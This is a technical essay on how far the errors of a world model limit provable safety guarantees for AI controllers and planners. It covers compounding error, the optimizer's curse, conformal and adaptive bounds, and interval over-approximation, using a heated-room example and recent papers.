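If ε is 0.001 and *n* is 1,000, the guaranteed probability of safety is only 0.37. For 99% safety over 10,000 steps, ε has to be about one in a million, and direct evidence for such an ε requires three million error-free steps. A controller that acts once an hour takes nearly 14 months to complete 10,000 steps and would take 342 years to complete three million. A controller that acts ten times a second completes 10,000 steps in 17 minutes and three million in three and a half days, but in practice it would need much longer to provide the evidence because successive tenths of a second are far from independent.

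Hardly any temperature prediction is exactly right, so the model can count as wrong only when its error exceeds the safety margin *m* from the first section. In the calibration example, the error at 4 °C outside had a 2.5% chance of exceeding 0.44 °C. With that margin, the formula gives a probability of safety of at least 28% over 50 steps. This bound is too pessimistic if it stays 4 °C outside throughout. The discrepancy is a fixed function of the conditions, so it would exceed the margin at every step or at none, and the 97.5% chance of staying within the margin at one step applies to the whole period.

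The formula is also pessimistic because a wrong prediction doesn't always lead to harm. If only one error in ten caused harm, the 0.37 would become 0.90. But the verifier would need to know how often errors cause harm, which is a further claim about the world.

In another respect, the formula is too optimistic. It multiplies probabilities, so ε has to hold at each step given any error-free history, a condition the paper doesn't state. Suppose a technician switches off the heating for one randomly chosen hour in every 1,000, and the model omits this. The model is wrong in any given hour with probability 0.001, but it is certain to be wrong once over the 1,000 hours. If the first 999 hours pass without a shutdown, the model is certain to be wrong in the last hour.

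If the modellers know only the unconditional probability at each step, they can add the probabilities up, which guarantees safety with probability at least 1 − *n*ε. In the first example this bound is zero, so it guarantees nothing. When *n*ε is small, the two formulas hardly differ, and both give 99% for 10,000 steps at one in a million. A verifier who wants a strong guarantee can therefore use the weaker assumption and get nearly the same bound.

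### When the model predicts probabilities

Many world models predict a probability for each possible next state, and these probabilities can be slightly off at every step. The usual measure of this error is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If the model gives a window a 1% chance of blowing open in the next hour and the true chance is 1.1%, the total variation is at least 0.001.

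Suppose it is at most ε at every state and action. For any event *A* that depends on the first *H* steps, such as a room overheating, the probabilities in the world and in the model then satisfy

$$|P_{\text{world}}(A) - P_{\text{model}}(A)| \;\le\; 1-(1-\varepsilon)^H \;\le\; H\varepsilon$$

The proof runs the model and the world side by side, a technique known as coupling. Both start in the same state, and the policy chooses the same action in both. The two distributions over the next state share at least 1 − ε of their probability, so the next states can be drawn jointly in a way that makes them differ with probability at most ε. The same bound applies at each later step as long as the states still match, so the chance that they differ at any point within *H* steps is at most 1 − (1 − ε)<sup>*H*</sup>. If they never differ, *A* happens in both the model and the world or in neither. *Dual-Frontier*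 (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a theory of when an AI agent should trust its world model, uses the same argument.

If the total variation distance between the three-room model and a real building were at most 0.001 everywhere, the probability proved to be 0.95 over 50 steps in the model would still be at least 0.90 in the building.

Harm that accumulates is more sensitive to the horizon. If each step can do at most *R* of damage and the model assesses the damage in each state correctly, the expected total can be off by

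$$\frac{H(H-1)}{2}\,R\,\varepsilon$$

because an early separation can affect every later step. Zhu and colleagues give an example that reaches this value when ε is very small. Over 1,000 steps with ε at one in a million, the probability of an accident changes by at most 0.001, while the expected total damage can change by half of what a single step could do at worst.

Total variation penalizes small errors in physical models heavily. The noise in the room equation has a standard deviation of 0.1 °C. If the predicted temperature of one room is off by 0.01 °C at each step, the total variation is 0.04, and the bound *H*ε reaches 1 after 25 steps, which makes it uninformative. To keep *H*ε below 1% over 50 steps, the error would have to stay below 0.00005 °C. Yet a constant error of 0.01 °C per step in every room can shift the temperatures by at most 0.22 °C if the heater settings stay the same,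 because a warmer room loses more heat. A verifier who uses this fact needs a margin of only 0.22 °C.

Zhu and colleagues construct a case in which the total variation is 1, its maximum, but the model predicts the value of every policy exactly because it is wrong only about a variable that has no effect on the outcome. A small total variation is therefore sufficient for a guarantee but not necessary.

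### What "every state and action" requires

The theorem assumes a bound that holds at every state and action the policy might reach, but a calibration posterior gives a separate probability for each condition. If a statistician has a 95% interval for the discrepancy at each of 100 conditions, far enough apart to be independent, the chance that all 100 intervals contain the true discrepancy is 0.6%. To have 95% confidence in all of them, she has to widen them from 2 standard deviations to about 3.5. The wider intervals then depend on the far tails of the prior, where she has the least evidence.

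Even the wider intervals hold only with some probability, since a normal distribution has no upper limit. Let γ be the probability that the error exceeds its bound somewhere the policy could go, and *p* the probability of harm that the verifier has proved inside the model. Then

$$P(\text{harm}) \;\le\; p + H\varepsilon + \gamma$$

γ should also include the probability of errors of a kind that the discrepancy prior excludes. If that probability is 5%, as the previous section suggested it could be for a new world model, this bound on harm cannot fall below 5%, no matter how short the horizon or how good the proof.

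A model with a small average error in the logs may have a large one under a new controller. Suppose that in every state, the new controller has at most a 1% chance of choosing a different action from the old one. Its actions gradually lead to different states, and after 100 steps the general bound that Zhu and colleagues prove no longer guarantees that the two controllers have any situations in common. If the engineers can show that the new controller produces no combination of state and action more than ten times as often as the old one, the model's average error is at most ten times as large as in the logs. No such factor exists if the new controller takes an action that nobody has tried.

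The direct solution is to test every action in every state. Zhu and colleagues give a formula for the number of trials when there are finitely many states. With *D* states, *m* combinations of state and action, and *n* trials of each combination, the observed frequencies are within

$$a_n = \sqrt{\frac{D\ln 2 + \ln(4m/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

of the true probabilities in total variation, everywhere at once, with probability at least 1 − α. For a toy world with 16 states and four actions, reaching 0.001 with 95% confidence takes 9.8 million trials of each combination, or about 630 million in total. Engineers could do this for a small piece of software that they can reset at will, but not for a power grid. Where such an audit is feasible, it covers every policy, including one that a planner chooses afterwards.

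### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

AI systems often choose actions by search. A planner generates many plans, predicts the outcome of each with the world model and picks the one with the best prediction. Each prediction is the true outcome plus an error, so the planner favours plans whose outcomes the model overestimates. Smith and Winkler analysed this effect for business decisions in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006).

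Suppose *n* plans are equally good and the model's errors are independent and normal, with a standard deviation of 1. The plan that looks best is then overrated on average by

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\; n\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx$$

where φ is the density of the normal distribution and Φ its cumulative probability. This is 0.85 standard deviations for three plans, 3.2 for a thousand and 4.9 for a million. With the standard deviation of 0.40 °C from the calibration example, the best-looking of a million plans would turn out 1.9 °C worse than predicted on average, while a 95% interval for one plan chosen in advance allows only 0.8 °C.

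The effect is weaker when the plans differ in quality. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) report that the average disappointment with three options falls from 0.85 to 0.54 when their true values lie one standard deviation apart, and to 0.07 when they lie three apart (the original paper gave 0.22 and 0.00). The effect is also weaker when the model's errors are similar across plans. If the model overrates all plans by the same amount, choosing among them adds no bias, although the shared error remains.

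Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian. If the true values of the plans vary around a mean μ with variance τ², and the errors have variance *s*², the decision-maker should replace each estimate *v* by

$$\mu + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}\,(v-\mu)$$

The best plan is then no longer overrated on average. More generally, a correct posterior remains valid after a search, because the planner learns nothing about the world by comparing predictions. Credible intervals therefore have an advantage over coverage guarantees, such as those from conformal prediction, which can fail on the cases that a search selects. But this advantage depends on the prior. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) warn in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* that Bayesian analysis is sensitive to the prior, and arguably more so under selection. A search over a million plans will tend to select those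 for which the discrepancy prior understates the error.

Testing the model on fresh data doesn't remove the problem. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, simulated a programme that assigns refugees to cities to improve their chances of employment. They built the simulation so that no assignment could beat a random one. The standard method fits a model to past outcomes, uses it to find the best assignment and then uses a model to estimate the benefit. It reported gains of about 60%, similar to the 22 to 75% in published work on real programmes. (One of the teams behind that work has since established gains without relying on such a model.)

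Bastani and colleagues also prove that the false gains can be arbitrarily large even if the model is accurate on held-out data, the past assignments were random, the model family contains the true model, and the analysts use separate data to choose the policy and to evaluate it. Splitting the data removes the effect of random noise, but two models of the same kind can share a systematic bias, which may be negligible across past cases but large across the cases a new policy creates. Model discrepancy is also a systematic error, so a world model can pass its validation tests and still lead a planner to choose a bad policy.

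### Planners that exploit learned models

Tian, Wen and Li (*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, 2026) measured this effect in published world models that predict how a neural network's compressed representation of camera images will change. In one task, an agent has to pass through a door between two rooms to reach a position shown in a picture. The planner samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the best predicted scores, and samples new ones around them, for 30 rounds. The researchers carried out the current plan after every round to see whether it worked.

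After 11 rounds, the plan solved 56% of the problems. After 30 rounds it solved 39%, and after 60 it solved 28%, although the predicted cost kept falling. The round-30 plan failed on 52% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. The researchers traced the failures to the training data, in which the agent moved two units per unit of action in the images but only one in the recorded positions. The model therefore underestimated how far an action would move the agent, and the search settled on actions that were too large. The error had not shown up in the model's validation loss. When the researchers retrained the model on corrected positions, success rose to 82%.

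In this task, the model's own outputs barely separated failing plans from successful ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Tian and colleagues found that the predicted cost scored 0.51 and the best score based on the predicted states reached 0.56. Limiting actions to the range of the training data only raised success after 30 rounds from 39% to 52%. In another task, nearly all the actions in the failing plans were individually within range, but the model mispredicted the effect of combining them.

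Exploitation was common but not universal. In seven of thirteen combinations of model, task and planner, the final plan failed on 14 to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved, and in the other six it failed on at most 8%. Replanning can hide or reduce the problem. In the two-room task, the standard procedure raised success to 88% by stopping each search after 10 rounds and letting the agent plan again from wherever it ended up.

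A more powerful search doesn't always exploit the model more. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared planners that follow the model's gradients with planners that sample. All of them overestimated their returns, by 2.05 to 2.19 points at the shortest planning horizon and 2.41 to 2.56 at the longest. The paper attributes this overestimation to how it fitted its value estimates, and it found no evidence that combining gradients with sampling exploited the model more than sampling alone. How much a planner exploits the model seems to depend on whether its search can reach states where the model has a large error.

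One response is to keep the search close to the training data. *Skill-JEPA* (2026) proves that a model's average error on the first candidates a planner samples is at most its average error on the training distribution plus a penalty for the mismatch between the two distributions. The bound no longer applies directly once the planner starts selecting the candidates that look best and concentrating on them. *Back on Track* (2026) samples actions near those a robot's existing policy would take, and reports that this reduces exploitation but does not eliminate it.

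### Penalising uncertain plans

A planner can also count uncertainty as a cost. Let *ĉ(a)* be the predicted cost of plan *a*, *c(a)* its true cost and *u(a)* a penalty. The planner chooses the plan *a*\* with the lowest *ĉ(a)* + *u(a)*. If the penalty is at least as large as the model's error for every plan that the search might consider, then for every such plan *a*

$$c(a^*) \;\le\; \hat c(a^*) + u(a^*) \;\le\; \hat c(a) + u(a) \;\le\; c(a) + 2u(a)$$

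The first inequality matters most for safety. It shows that the true cost of the chosen plan never exceeds its penalised cost, so a verifier can accept the plan if the penalised cost is below the permitted limit. The rest of the chain shows that the planner gives up little performance if the model can accurately predict the outcome of at least one good plan.

A much weaker condition is enough to improve planning. Tian and colleagues' penalty uses a second network that infers, from each pair of successive predicted states, the combined action that should have connected them. It then penalises plans whose actions don't match. Write *r* for this mismatch and λ for its weight. The planner prefers a genuine plan to one that only looks good when

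$$\lambda\,\big[r(\text{false plan}) - r(\text{genuine plan})\big] \;>\; \hat c(\text{genuine plan}) - \hat c(\text{false plan})$$

The consistency penalty ranks a false plan below the alternative only if the false plan is less consistent with its own prediction, by more than the model's mistaken preference for it. In the two-room task, the penalty raised the success rate from 39% to 76% without correcting the faulty data. But this condition only determines how plans rank. It doesn't bound the true cost of the chosen plan, and 24% of the plans still failed.

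Penalizing disagreement among several models is more common, but with five models it raised success in the same task to only 61%. The five models probably all learned from the same faulty positions, so they would have agreed on much of the error. More generally, Zhu and colleagues note that confidence, disagreement and similar scores do not establish an error bound until somebody shows that they exceed the actual error for the decisions in question.

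The penalty could be the standard deviation from a calibrated discrepancy, multiplied by a factor that allows for the search. If the errors are normal and the standard deviations correct, a penalty of 1.6 standard deviations covers the error of one plan, chosen in advance, with 95% probability. A penalty of 5.3 standard deviations is enough to cover the errors of a million plans at once with the same probability. The records of physical measurements in the previous section suggest that real errors have much fatter tails than a normal distribution.

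Zhu and colleagues apply the same logic relative to an existing controller. Their agent departs from the controller's behaviour only if the predicted improvement exceeds a bound on the model's error plus the uncertainty of the estimate. Otherwise, it does what the controller would do. In simulated worlds with 16 states and four actions, this rule reduced harmful uses of the model from 5.10% to 0.30% over 11,520 decisions. Falling back on the controller is safe only if its behaviour is safe in the new situation.

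## Error bounds that assume no form of error

A margin from a calibrated discrepancy depends on the prior for the discrepancy. In the heated room, doubling the assumed typical size of the discrepancy raised the margin from 0.44 to 1.20 °C. Conformal prediction gives a margin without such a prior. An engineer runs the model on cases that weren't used to fit it, sorts its errors by size and uses one of the largest as the bound.

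### A bound from ranks

The engineer first chooses α, the share of future cases in which the error may exceed the bound. She then gives each of *n* held-out cases a score that is higher when the model's error is worse. For an upper temperature limit, the score can be the real temperature minus the predicted one, since only upward errors matter. She sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one with rank

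$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. This score is the bound.

Suppose she has 19 held-out days, and the three largest errors are 0.33, 0.38 and 0.52 °C. If α is 10%, *k* is 18 and the bound is 0.38 °C. A verifier who proves that the predicted temperature stays at or below 20.62 °C can conclude that tomorrow's real temperature will stay at or below 21 °C with probability at least 90%. If α is 5%, *k* is 19 and the bound is 0.52 °C.

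The proof only involves counting. Put tomorrow's error together with the 19 earlier ones. If the order of the days carries no information, which is the assumption of exchangeability, tomorrow's error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20. It exceeds the 18th of the earlier errors only if it ranks 19th or 20th, which has a probability of 2 in 20. In general,

$$P(\text{new error exceeds the bound}) \le \frac{n+1-k}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

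This argument does not depend on what causes the errors. An error may jump suddenly or depend on a variable that nobody recorded. If trains disturb a tenth of a collider's calibration measurements and a tenth of its later ones, the ranking already includes their effect, even if no physicist has thought of trains. This is an advantage over methods that need a list of possible errors, because an unlisted cause does not invalidate the bound as long as it acts as often in deployment as it did in calibration.

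A rough model of the error is still useful for making the bound narrower where the world model is good. Zhu and colleagues first fit a function *u(x)* that predicts the size of the error in situation *x*, and then rank the amounts by which the actual errors *e* exceed this prediction. With *q<sub>(k)</sub>* as the *k*-th smallest value of *e* − *u*, the bound is

$$B(x) = \max\{0,\; u(x) + q_{(k)}\}$$

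A poor choice of *u* makes the bounds wider than necessary, but it doesn't reduce their coverage. The engineer could use her Gaussian process's standard deviation as *u*. If she had chosen σ badly, the ranking would correct for it on average, at least on days like those in the calibration set.

### What a low error rate costs

The rank *k* must not exceed *n*, because there is no score beyond the largest. This requires

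$$n + 1 \ge \frac{1}{\alpha}$$

An α of 5% therefore requires at least 19 cases, and an α of one in a million requires 999,999. With fewer cases, the bound is infinite. No other use of the ranks would avoid this, because the next error has a 1/(*n* + 1) chance of exceeding all *n* earlier ones, and the method does not limit by how much.

The stated rate is also an average over the calibration sets the engineer could have drawn. If she uses the largest of 19 errors as her bound, future errors exceed it 5% of the time on average, but there is a 14% chance that the errors on her 19 days were so small that the true rate is above 10%. With 999,999 cases and an α of one in a million, there is a 37% chance that the true rate is above one in a million. To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than that, she needs three million cases, as many as the rule of three requires for clean trials.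 Conformal prediction makes no assumption about the form of the error, but it doesn't reduce the number of cases needed to rule out rare events.

A guarantee for a whole period needs more data than one for a single step. To keep the probability of any miss below δ over *T* steps, the engineer can calibrate each step at δ/*T*. If a controller acts once an hour and she wants at most a one in 1,000 chance of a miss in a year, she needs about 8.8 million hourly cases, which is 1,000 years of records. She could instead score each year by its largest error, which would still take 999 years of records but would avoid treating neighbouring hours as separate pieces of evidence.

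New kinds of situation weaken the bound, as they do with clean trials. If deployment differs from the calibration cases by at most *d* in total variation, the probability of a miss is at most α + *d*. A *d* of 1% raises the bound from 5% to 6% when α is 5%, but from one in a million to just over 1% when α is one in a million.

### Calibrated margins for robots that plan from images

In *Pixels to Proofs*, Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) used conformal bounds to plan safely with a learned world model. Their model compresses camera images into a short list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts how an action will change it. They compared its predictions with recorded transitions. They used the errors in half of the transitions to estimate the shape of an ellipsoid, then ranked the errors in the other half to set its size.

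The planner treats every error inside the ellipsoid as possible. It calculates the set of states that the robot could reach over the next 5 or 10 steps and searches for a plan that keeps the whole set out of the forbidden region. Because nobody can write down the forbidden region in latent coordinates, Nath and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise it. They then calibrated the classifier's threshold on held-out images of known violations, so that the probability of missing a new violation would be no higher than a chosen limit.

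They tested the planner on three simulated tasks. In the first, an arm with two joints had to reach a target without folding back on itself. In the second, an arm had to move a cube while keeping its gripper below 9 cm, and in the third, two arms had to carry a rope over a bump. Each task had 35 combinations of start and goal. The last column shows a planner with the same constraints but no allowance for model error:

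| Task | Transitions ranked | Target error rate | Safe runs with the calibrated margin | Safe runs without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-joint arm | 100,000 | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| Cube | 49,400 | 10% | 94% | 31% |
| Rope | 40,000 | 40% | 100% | 69% |

The margin clearly helped with the cube and the rope. It had a modest drawback on the rope task, where the planner was always safe but reached the goal in only 89% of runs. The rope result also shows that a high safety rate doesn't directly test the bound. A target error rate of 40% would be useless as a guarantee, yet no run was unsafe, probably because most prediction errors don't push the rope towards the bump. Even 35 runs without a violation are compatible with a violation rate of 8%.

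The theorem covers less than these results. It applies to a single plan of 5 or 10 steps, but the controller replans after every step, so the theorem doesn't bound the probability of a violation over the whole task. It also assumes that the planner's linear approximation of the world model is accurate enough for the calculated sets to be correct. The classifier can fail separately, and the theorem's bound doesn't include that error probability.

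The most important assumption is that errors made while the planner controls the robot are exchangeable with the calibration errors. The calibration transitions came from expert runs like those that trained the model. Nath and colleagues support the assumption by varying the starts and goals and by confining the planner to a region that contains about 90% of the calibration states. This keeps the planner away from unfamiliar states, but the planner can still combine familiar states and actions in unfamiliar ways. Tian and colleagues found in experiments that such combinations were enough to make a world model predict wrongly. The number of transitions also overstates the evidence, because steps from the same run resemble each other.

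### Coverage on average, in each situation and after selection

Suppose the heat pump from an earlier section shuts down on the one night in 100 when it is colder than −10 °C, and the room is then 4 °C colder than predicted. The engineer now cares about the lower limit, so she ranks the errors by how far the room fell below the prediction. If she has 1,000 nights of records and sets α to 5%, her bound may well be 0.4 °C. The bound is valid on average because these very cold nights are only 1% of the total, and it is allowed to fail on 5%. But it fails on every one of them, when the occupants most need the heating.

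She can calibrate separately for very cold nights. Zhu and colleagues prove that the same rank argument then applies within each group, if she defines the groups without looking at the calibration errors. But each group needs its own data. At 5%, she needs at least 19 very cold nights, which takes about 1,900 nights of records. At 0.1%, she needs 999 such nights, or about 270 years of records. She also has to know to group by outdoor temperature. If the heat pump failed when the mains voltage was low, grouping by temperature would not separate those nights from the others.

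Using finer groups does not guarantee coverage in every single situation. An outdoor temperature of exactly −12.37 °C, with a particular wind and number of people in the room, may never occur twice. The engineer can then learn about the error there only from similar nights, so she has to assume something about how quickly the error changes between them. She made the same assumption when she chose the length scale of a Gaussian process. Conformal prediction avoids this assumption only if she accepts coverage that holds on average across situations.

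Selection by the AI system causes a different problem. The error bound in Zhu and colleagues' rule for accepting a revised action can be a conformal one. If it fails with probability at most α, and the rule's allowance for uncertainty in the predicted gain fails with probability at most δ, then

$$P(\text{accepted and not beneficial}) \le \alpha + \delta$$

This is the share of all proposals, including those the agent rejects. If the agent accepts a share *p* of them, the bound among accepted revisions is weaker, at (α + δ)/*p*. With α + δ at 5% and one proposal in ten accepted, half of the accepted revisions could be harmful without violating the guarantee. The optimizer's curse predicts that a search will favour overrated plans, which makes it more likely that errors concentrate among the accepted revisions.

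The gate (the rule for accepting revisions) improved decisions considerably in tests. Zhu and colleagues tested it on three benchmarks in which language models call software tools, using 20% of the requests for calibration and 80% for testing. On one of them, BFCL v4, the agent Llama-3.1-8B completed 69% of the tasks alone and 23% when it always followed the world model's revisions. It completed 78% with the gate, but only 70% when the gate lacked the term for the world model's error, so that term accounted for nearly all of the gate's benefit on this benchmark. These figures measure completed tasks, not the prevention of serious harm, and the calibration requests came from the same benchmarks as the test requests. A deployed agent would also need somebody to supply the right answers for its calibration cases.

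One way to get a guarantee that still holds after the planner selects a plan is to fix a pool of *m* plans before calibration and calibrate each at α/*m*, where α is the overall error rate. At an overall rate of 5%, this takes at least 19,999 cases for 1,000 plans and about 20 million for a million plans. Many planners have no fixed pool, however, because they generate new plans as they search.

A second approach is to audit every state and action, as described in the previous section. The audit stays valid whatever the planner chooses. Zhu and colleagues tested this on a simulated problem with only eight state-action pairs, and limited the probability of any false approval to 5%. One audit of 664 queries to the real environment covered 200 later decisions. Testing those 200 decisions separately to the same standard, with new queries for each, took 350,400 queries in total.

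The engineer can also calibrate only on plans that the planner chooses, by carrying them out and ranking their errors. Because the calibration then includes the selection, the guarantee applies to future plans that the same planner chooses in the same kinds of situations. However, she has to run the planner before she has certified it. Using the new bound as a safety check also changes which plans go ahead and which situations follow. Cao and Bansal (2026) acknowledge this difficulty for their safety filter in *When World Models Lie*. When the filter intervenes, the robot makes recovery movements, and if the calibration runs contained none, the new runs are no longer exchangeable with the old ones. Recalibrating with the filter switched on would help, provided nobody changes the filter afterwards.

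A safety guarantee needs at least this last kind of coverage, for the actions the system actually takes. An average over those actions may be enough when each miss does limited harm, such as leaving a room briefly too warm. When most of the possible harm comes from one rare kind of situation, such as a solar storm on a power grid, the guarantee also needs a separate bound for that situation. Meeting either requirement usually takes far more data than average coverage does.

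### Bounds that adjust after a miss

Exchangeability also fails when the world changes gradually, for example because a building's insulation deteriorates. Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, responds by changing the bound after every prediction. It uses a working error rate α<sub>t</sub>, which starts at the target α. After each step it applies the update

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

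where err<sub>t</sub> is 1 if the error exceeded the bound and 0 if it did not, and λ is a step size. The next bound is the one for the new working rate.

With a target miss rate of 10% and a λ of 0.05, each miss lowers the working rate by 0.045, which widens the next bound, while each success raises the rate by 0.005. Three misses in a row from the start bring the rate below zero, and the method then sets the bound to infinity until enough successes have raised the rate again.

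This feedback fixes the long-run error rate without any assumption about where the data come from. An infinite bound can't fail, so the working rate never falls below −λ. In the same way, the method gives a bound that always fails once the rate reaches 1, so the rate never rises above 1 + λ. Since the total of all the updates is the difference between the last working rate and the first, the misses can't drift far from the target. After *T* steps,

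$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t-\alpha\right| \le \frac{\max(\alpha,\,1-\alpha)+\lambda}{T\lambda}$$

For the 10% target, the share of misses after 1,000 steps must be between 8.1% and 11.9%, even if someone chose the errors to defeat the method. However, with the same λ, the right-hand side takes about 21 million steps to fall to one in a million, or about 2,400 years for a controller that acts once an hour.

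Cao and Bansal built a safety filter for robots on this method. At each step, the filter compares the latent state that the world model predicted with the one inferred from the new camera image. Adaptive conformal inference turns the recent differences into a radius around the next prediction. The filter switches to a cautious backup policy if the worst state it can find within that radius looks too dangerous.

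One of Cao and Bansal's simulations shows why it is useful to observe the error directly. They trained a car's world model on 1,500 runs on normal ground, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. A rival filter, which relied on disagreement among several predictors, barely reacted before the car crashed, because the predictors were all wrong in the same way. Cao and Bansal's filter used the difference between predicted and observed states, which rose sharply as soon as the car entered the zone. In response, the filter became more cautious and steered the car away from an obstacle.

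They also simulated a robot arm putting a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. They set the target miss rate to 20% and used 100 calibration runs to limit the radius's size. Their filter had the fewest failures when the world model made only ordinary errors. When they changed the model's time step or delayed its images, a filter that treated unfamiliar states as unsafe failed less often than theirs, but it frequently stalled the arm before the task was finished. In 480 runs on a real arm that threw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, they used 30 calibration runs and the same target miss rate. With delayed images, their filter rescued twice as many failing throws as the best alternative.

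The limit on the radius keeps the filter from becoming too cautious to be useful, but it weakens the coverage theorem. With the settings for the simulated arm, the theorem allows the error to exceed the radius in up to 47% of the steps of a 100-step run, and it allows a 5% chance of a larger share. The theorem also requires new runs to be exchangeable with the calibration runs, so the complete method loses the assumption-free guarantee of its adaptive part.

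Keeping the error within the radius does not ensure safety either. The filter rates each state with a value function learned in the same faulty world model, so it can rate even an accurately predicted next state wrongly. Cao and Bansal say that the method is reactive and gives no formal safety guarantee.

### The first irreversible failure

An adaptive bound widens only after an error has exceeded it, and the theorem does not rule out a catastrophe on the first miss. Suppose a water pipe bursts on the first night that the heat pump shuts down. The method records a miss and widens the bound for the following night, after the building has flooded.

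A method can achieve its target long-run miss rate without giving informative bounds. For example, a method that gave an infinite bound on nine days out of ten and an impossibly low one on the tenth would miss exactly 10% of the time. The long-run rate alone therefore provides no protection on any particular day.

Adaptation can still prevent an irreversible failure if the model's errors become visible before the harm occurs and there is time to respond. The slippery zone met this condition, because the car moved too fast for several steps before it came near the obstacle. A building that loses heat slightly faster than predicted on a mild evening gives a similar warning, but a heat pump that works normally until it shuts down does not. An adaptive bound, like staged deployment, therefore still relies on an assumption about the form of the error, namely that dangerous errors build up gradually.

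### Knowledge of the error or data from deployment

A Gaussian process and a conformal bound fail differently on a night far colder than any in the logs. The Gaussian process falls back on its prior, which an auditor can at least question. The conformal bound is the same as on a mild night unless the engineer has added a function *u(x)* that grows in the cold, and no calibration case supports the bound at that temperature with or without *u(x)*. For a pipe inside the wall that nobody has measured, she has no errors to rank, so she can't compute a conformal bound. A physical model with an error attached to each layer of insulation can still give a range for that pipe.

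On this comparison, conformal prediction is the better choice within the range of the data. It suits world models that make many similar predictions whose outcomes are soon known, such as a building's temperature an hour ahead or a grid's demand the next day, if a miss rate between 0.1% and 5% is acceptable. An engineer with such data doesn't have to defend a covariance rule or guess which causes of error she has overlooked. But the data have to come from deployment conditions, with the AI system choosing the actions and its safety checks switched on, and these are the hardest data to collect for a new system.

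## Enclosing the unknown error in a set, and monitoring for violations

Advocates of Guaranteed Safe AI prefer to set limits on the model's error without assigning probabilities within them, then ask the verifier for a proof that holds for every error within those limits. This requires neither the prior over unmeasured errors that a Gaussian process needs nor the measured errors that conformal prediction needs. Ammann (2025), in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, argues that such a model can leave much unspecified and still support a guarantee about the real world.

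### Models that permit too much

Let *R(x, u)* be the set of all states that the real system could reach next from state *x* under control *u*, and *F(x, u)* the set that the model permits. The model is a sound over-approximation if

$$R(x,u) \subseteq F(x,u) \quad \text{for every } x \text{ and } u \text{ in the operating domain}$$

If no path through the permitted sets leaves the safe region, no real path does either. But the model may permit dangerous paths that never happen, and the verifier will then reject a safe controller. Computer scientists call a model nondeterministic if it permits several next states without assigning them probabilities.

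Ammann gives the example of a model that implies only that a temperature will stay below 50 °C, which can be true without being exact. She distinguishes soundness, which means that everything the model implies is true, from completeness, which would mean that every truth follows from the model. A guarantee needs only soundness. However, a model that permitted every possible state would be sound and prove nothing. Similarly, a verifier can't use a limit of 50 °C to show that a room stays at or below 21 °C.

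Imprecise probability lies between a single distribution and a bare list of possibilities. The modeller replaces the one distribution with a set 𝒫 of distributions, and the verifier bounds the upper probability of harm, which is the worst value in the set:

$$\overline{P}(\text{harm}) = \sup_{P \in \mathcal{P}} P(\text{harm})$$

Suppose a room leaves its permitted range in a given hour with a probability of 0.1% if the window is closed and 10% if it is open. The modellers know only that the tenants have it open with a probability between 1% and 20%. The upper probability of leaving the range is then 2.1%. If the modellers know nothing about the tenants, the set includes every probability from 0 to 1, which is pure nondeterminism, and the upper probability is 10%.

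The effect of this caution grows over time. If the tenants can behave differently every hour within the stated limits, the upper probability over 50 hours is 65%. A modeller who assumed a single figure of 5% for the open window would have calculated 26%.

### Propagating an interval

Take one heated room and, to keep the arithmetic simple, let the heater add a fixed amount of heat *h* per step:

$$T_{k+1} = T_k + 0.045\,(T_e - T_k) + h + e_k, \qquad e_k \in [-0.4,\; 0.4]$$

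The modeller knows only that the error *e<sub>k</sub>* lies in the interval. The room starts at 19 °C and must stay between 17 and 21 °C. It is −1 °C outside, and an *h* of 0.9 °C per step would hold the room at 19 °C if there were no error.

At each step the room forgets 4.5% of its earlier deviation and may pick up another 0.4 °C. If *D<sub>k</sub>* is the largest possible deviation from 19 °C, then *D<sub>k+1</sub>* = 0.955*D<sub>k</sub>* + 0.4, which gives these sets:

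| Step | Temperatures that the model permits |
|---|---|
| 1 | 18.60 to 19.40 °C |
| 2 | 18.22 to 19.78 °C |
| 3 | 17.85 to 20.15 °C |
| 4 | 17.50 to 20.50 °C |
| 5 | 17.17 to 20.83 °C |
| 6 | 16.85 to 21.15 °C |
| Eventually | 10.1 to 27.9 °C |

The guarantee lasts for five steps. *T<sub>k</sub>* appears twice in the equation, and a verifier that treats the two appearances as separate unknowns will multiply the old deviation by 1.045 instead of 0.955. The guarantee then fails sooner, at step 5, and the interval grows without limit.

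Model discrepancy tends to persist, so the result is less pessimistic than it may look. A draught that the equation leaves out cools the room at every step, and a constant error of −0.4 °C would bring it down to 16.85 °C at step 6. If the errors were instead independent and normal, with 95% of them within 0.4 °C, the 95% interval for the room would never extend more than 1.35 °C either way.

So far the heater setting has been fixed. Feedback narrows the range of possible temperatures far more than better arithmetic does. A controller that reads an exact thermometer at every step and aims for 19 °C keeps the room between 18.6 and 19.4 °C as long as the error stays within its limits. The heater only needs to be able to supply any amount from 0.52 to 1.28 °C per step.

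### What a calibrated discrepancy can supply

Calibration is one way to get the interval. In the earlier example, a single thermometer reading gave a 95% interval of −1.14 to 0.44 °C for the room model's error when it was 4 °C outside. The verifier could add this interval to the model's prediction and propagate it in the same way.

The proof would then no longer cover everything the real system can do, because the interval has a 5% chance of missing the true error even if the statistician's prior is right. Reducing that chance requires a wider interval. If ±0.4 °C were a 95% interval from a normal distribution, an interval with a one-in-a-million chance of missing would be about ±1 °C, and the guarantee for the room would fail at step 3.

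Converting the posterior to an interval also loses information. Under the posterior, an error of 0.39 °C is much less likely than one of 0.01 °C, but the verifier treats all errors inside the interval the same.

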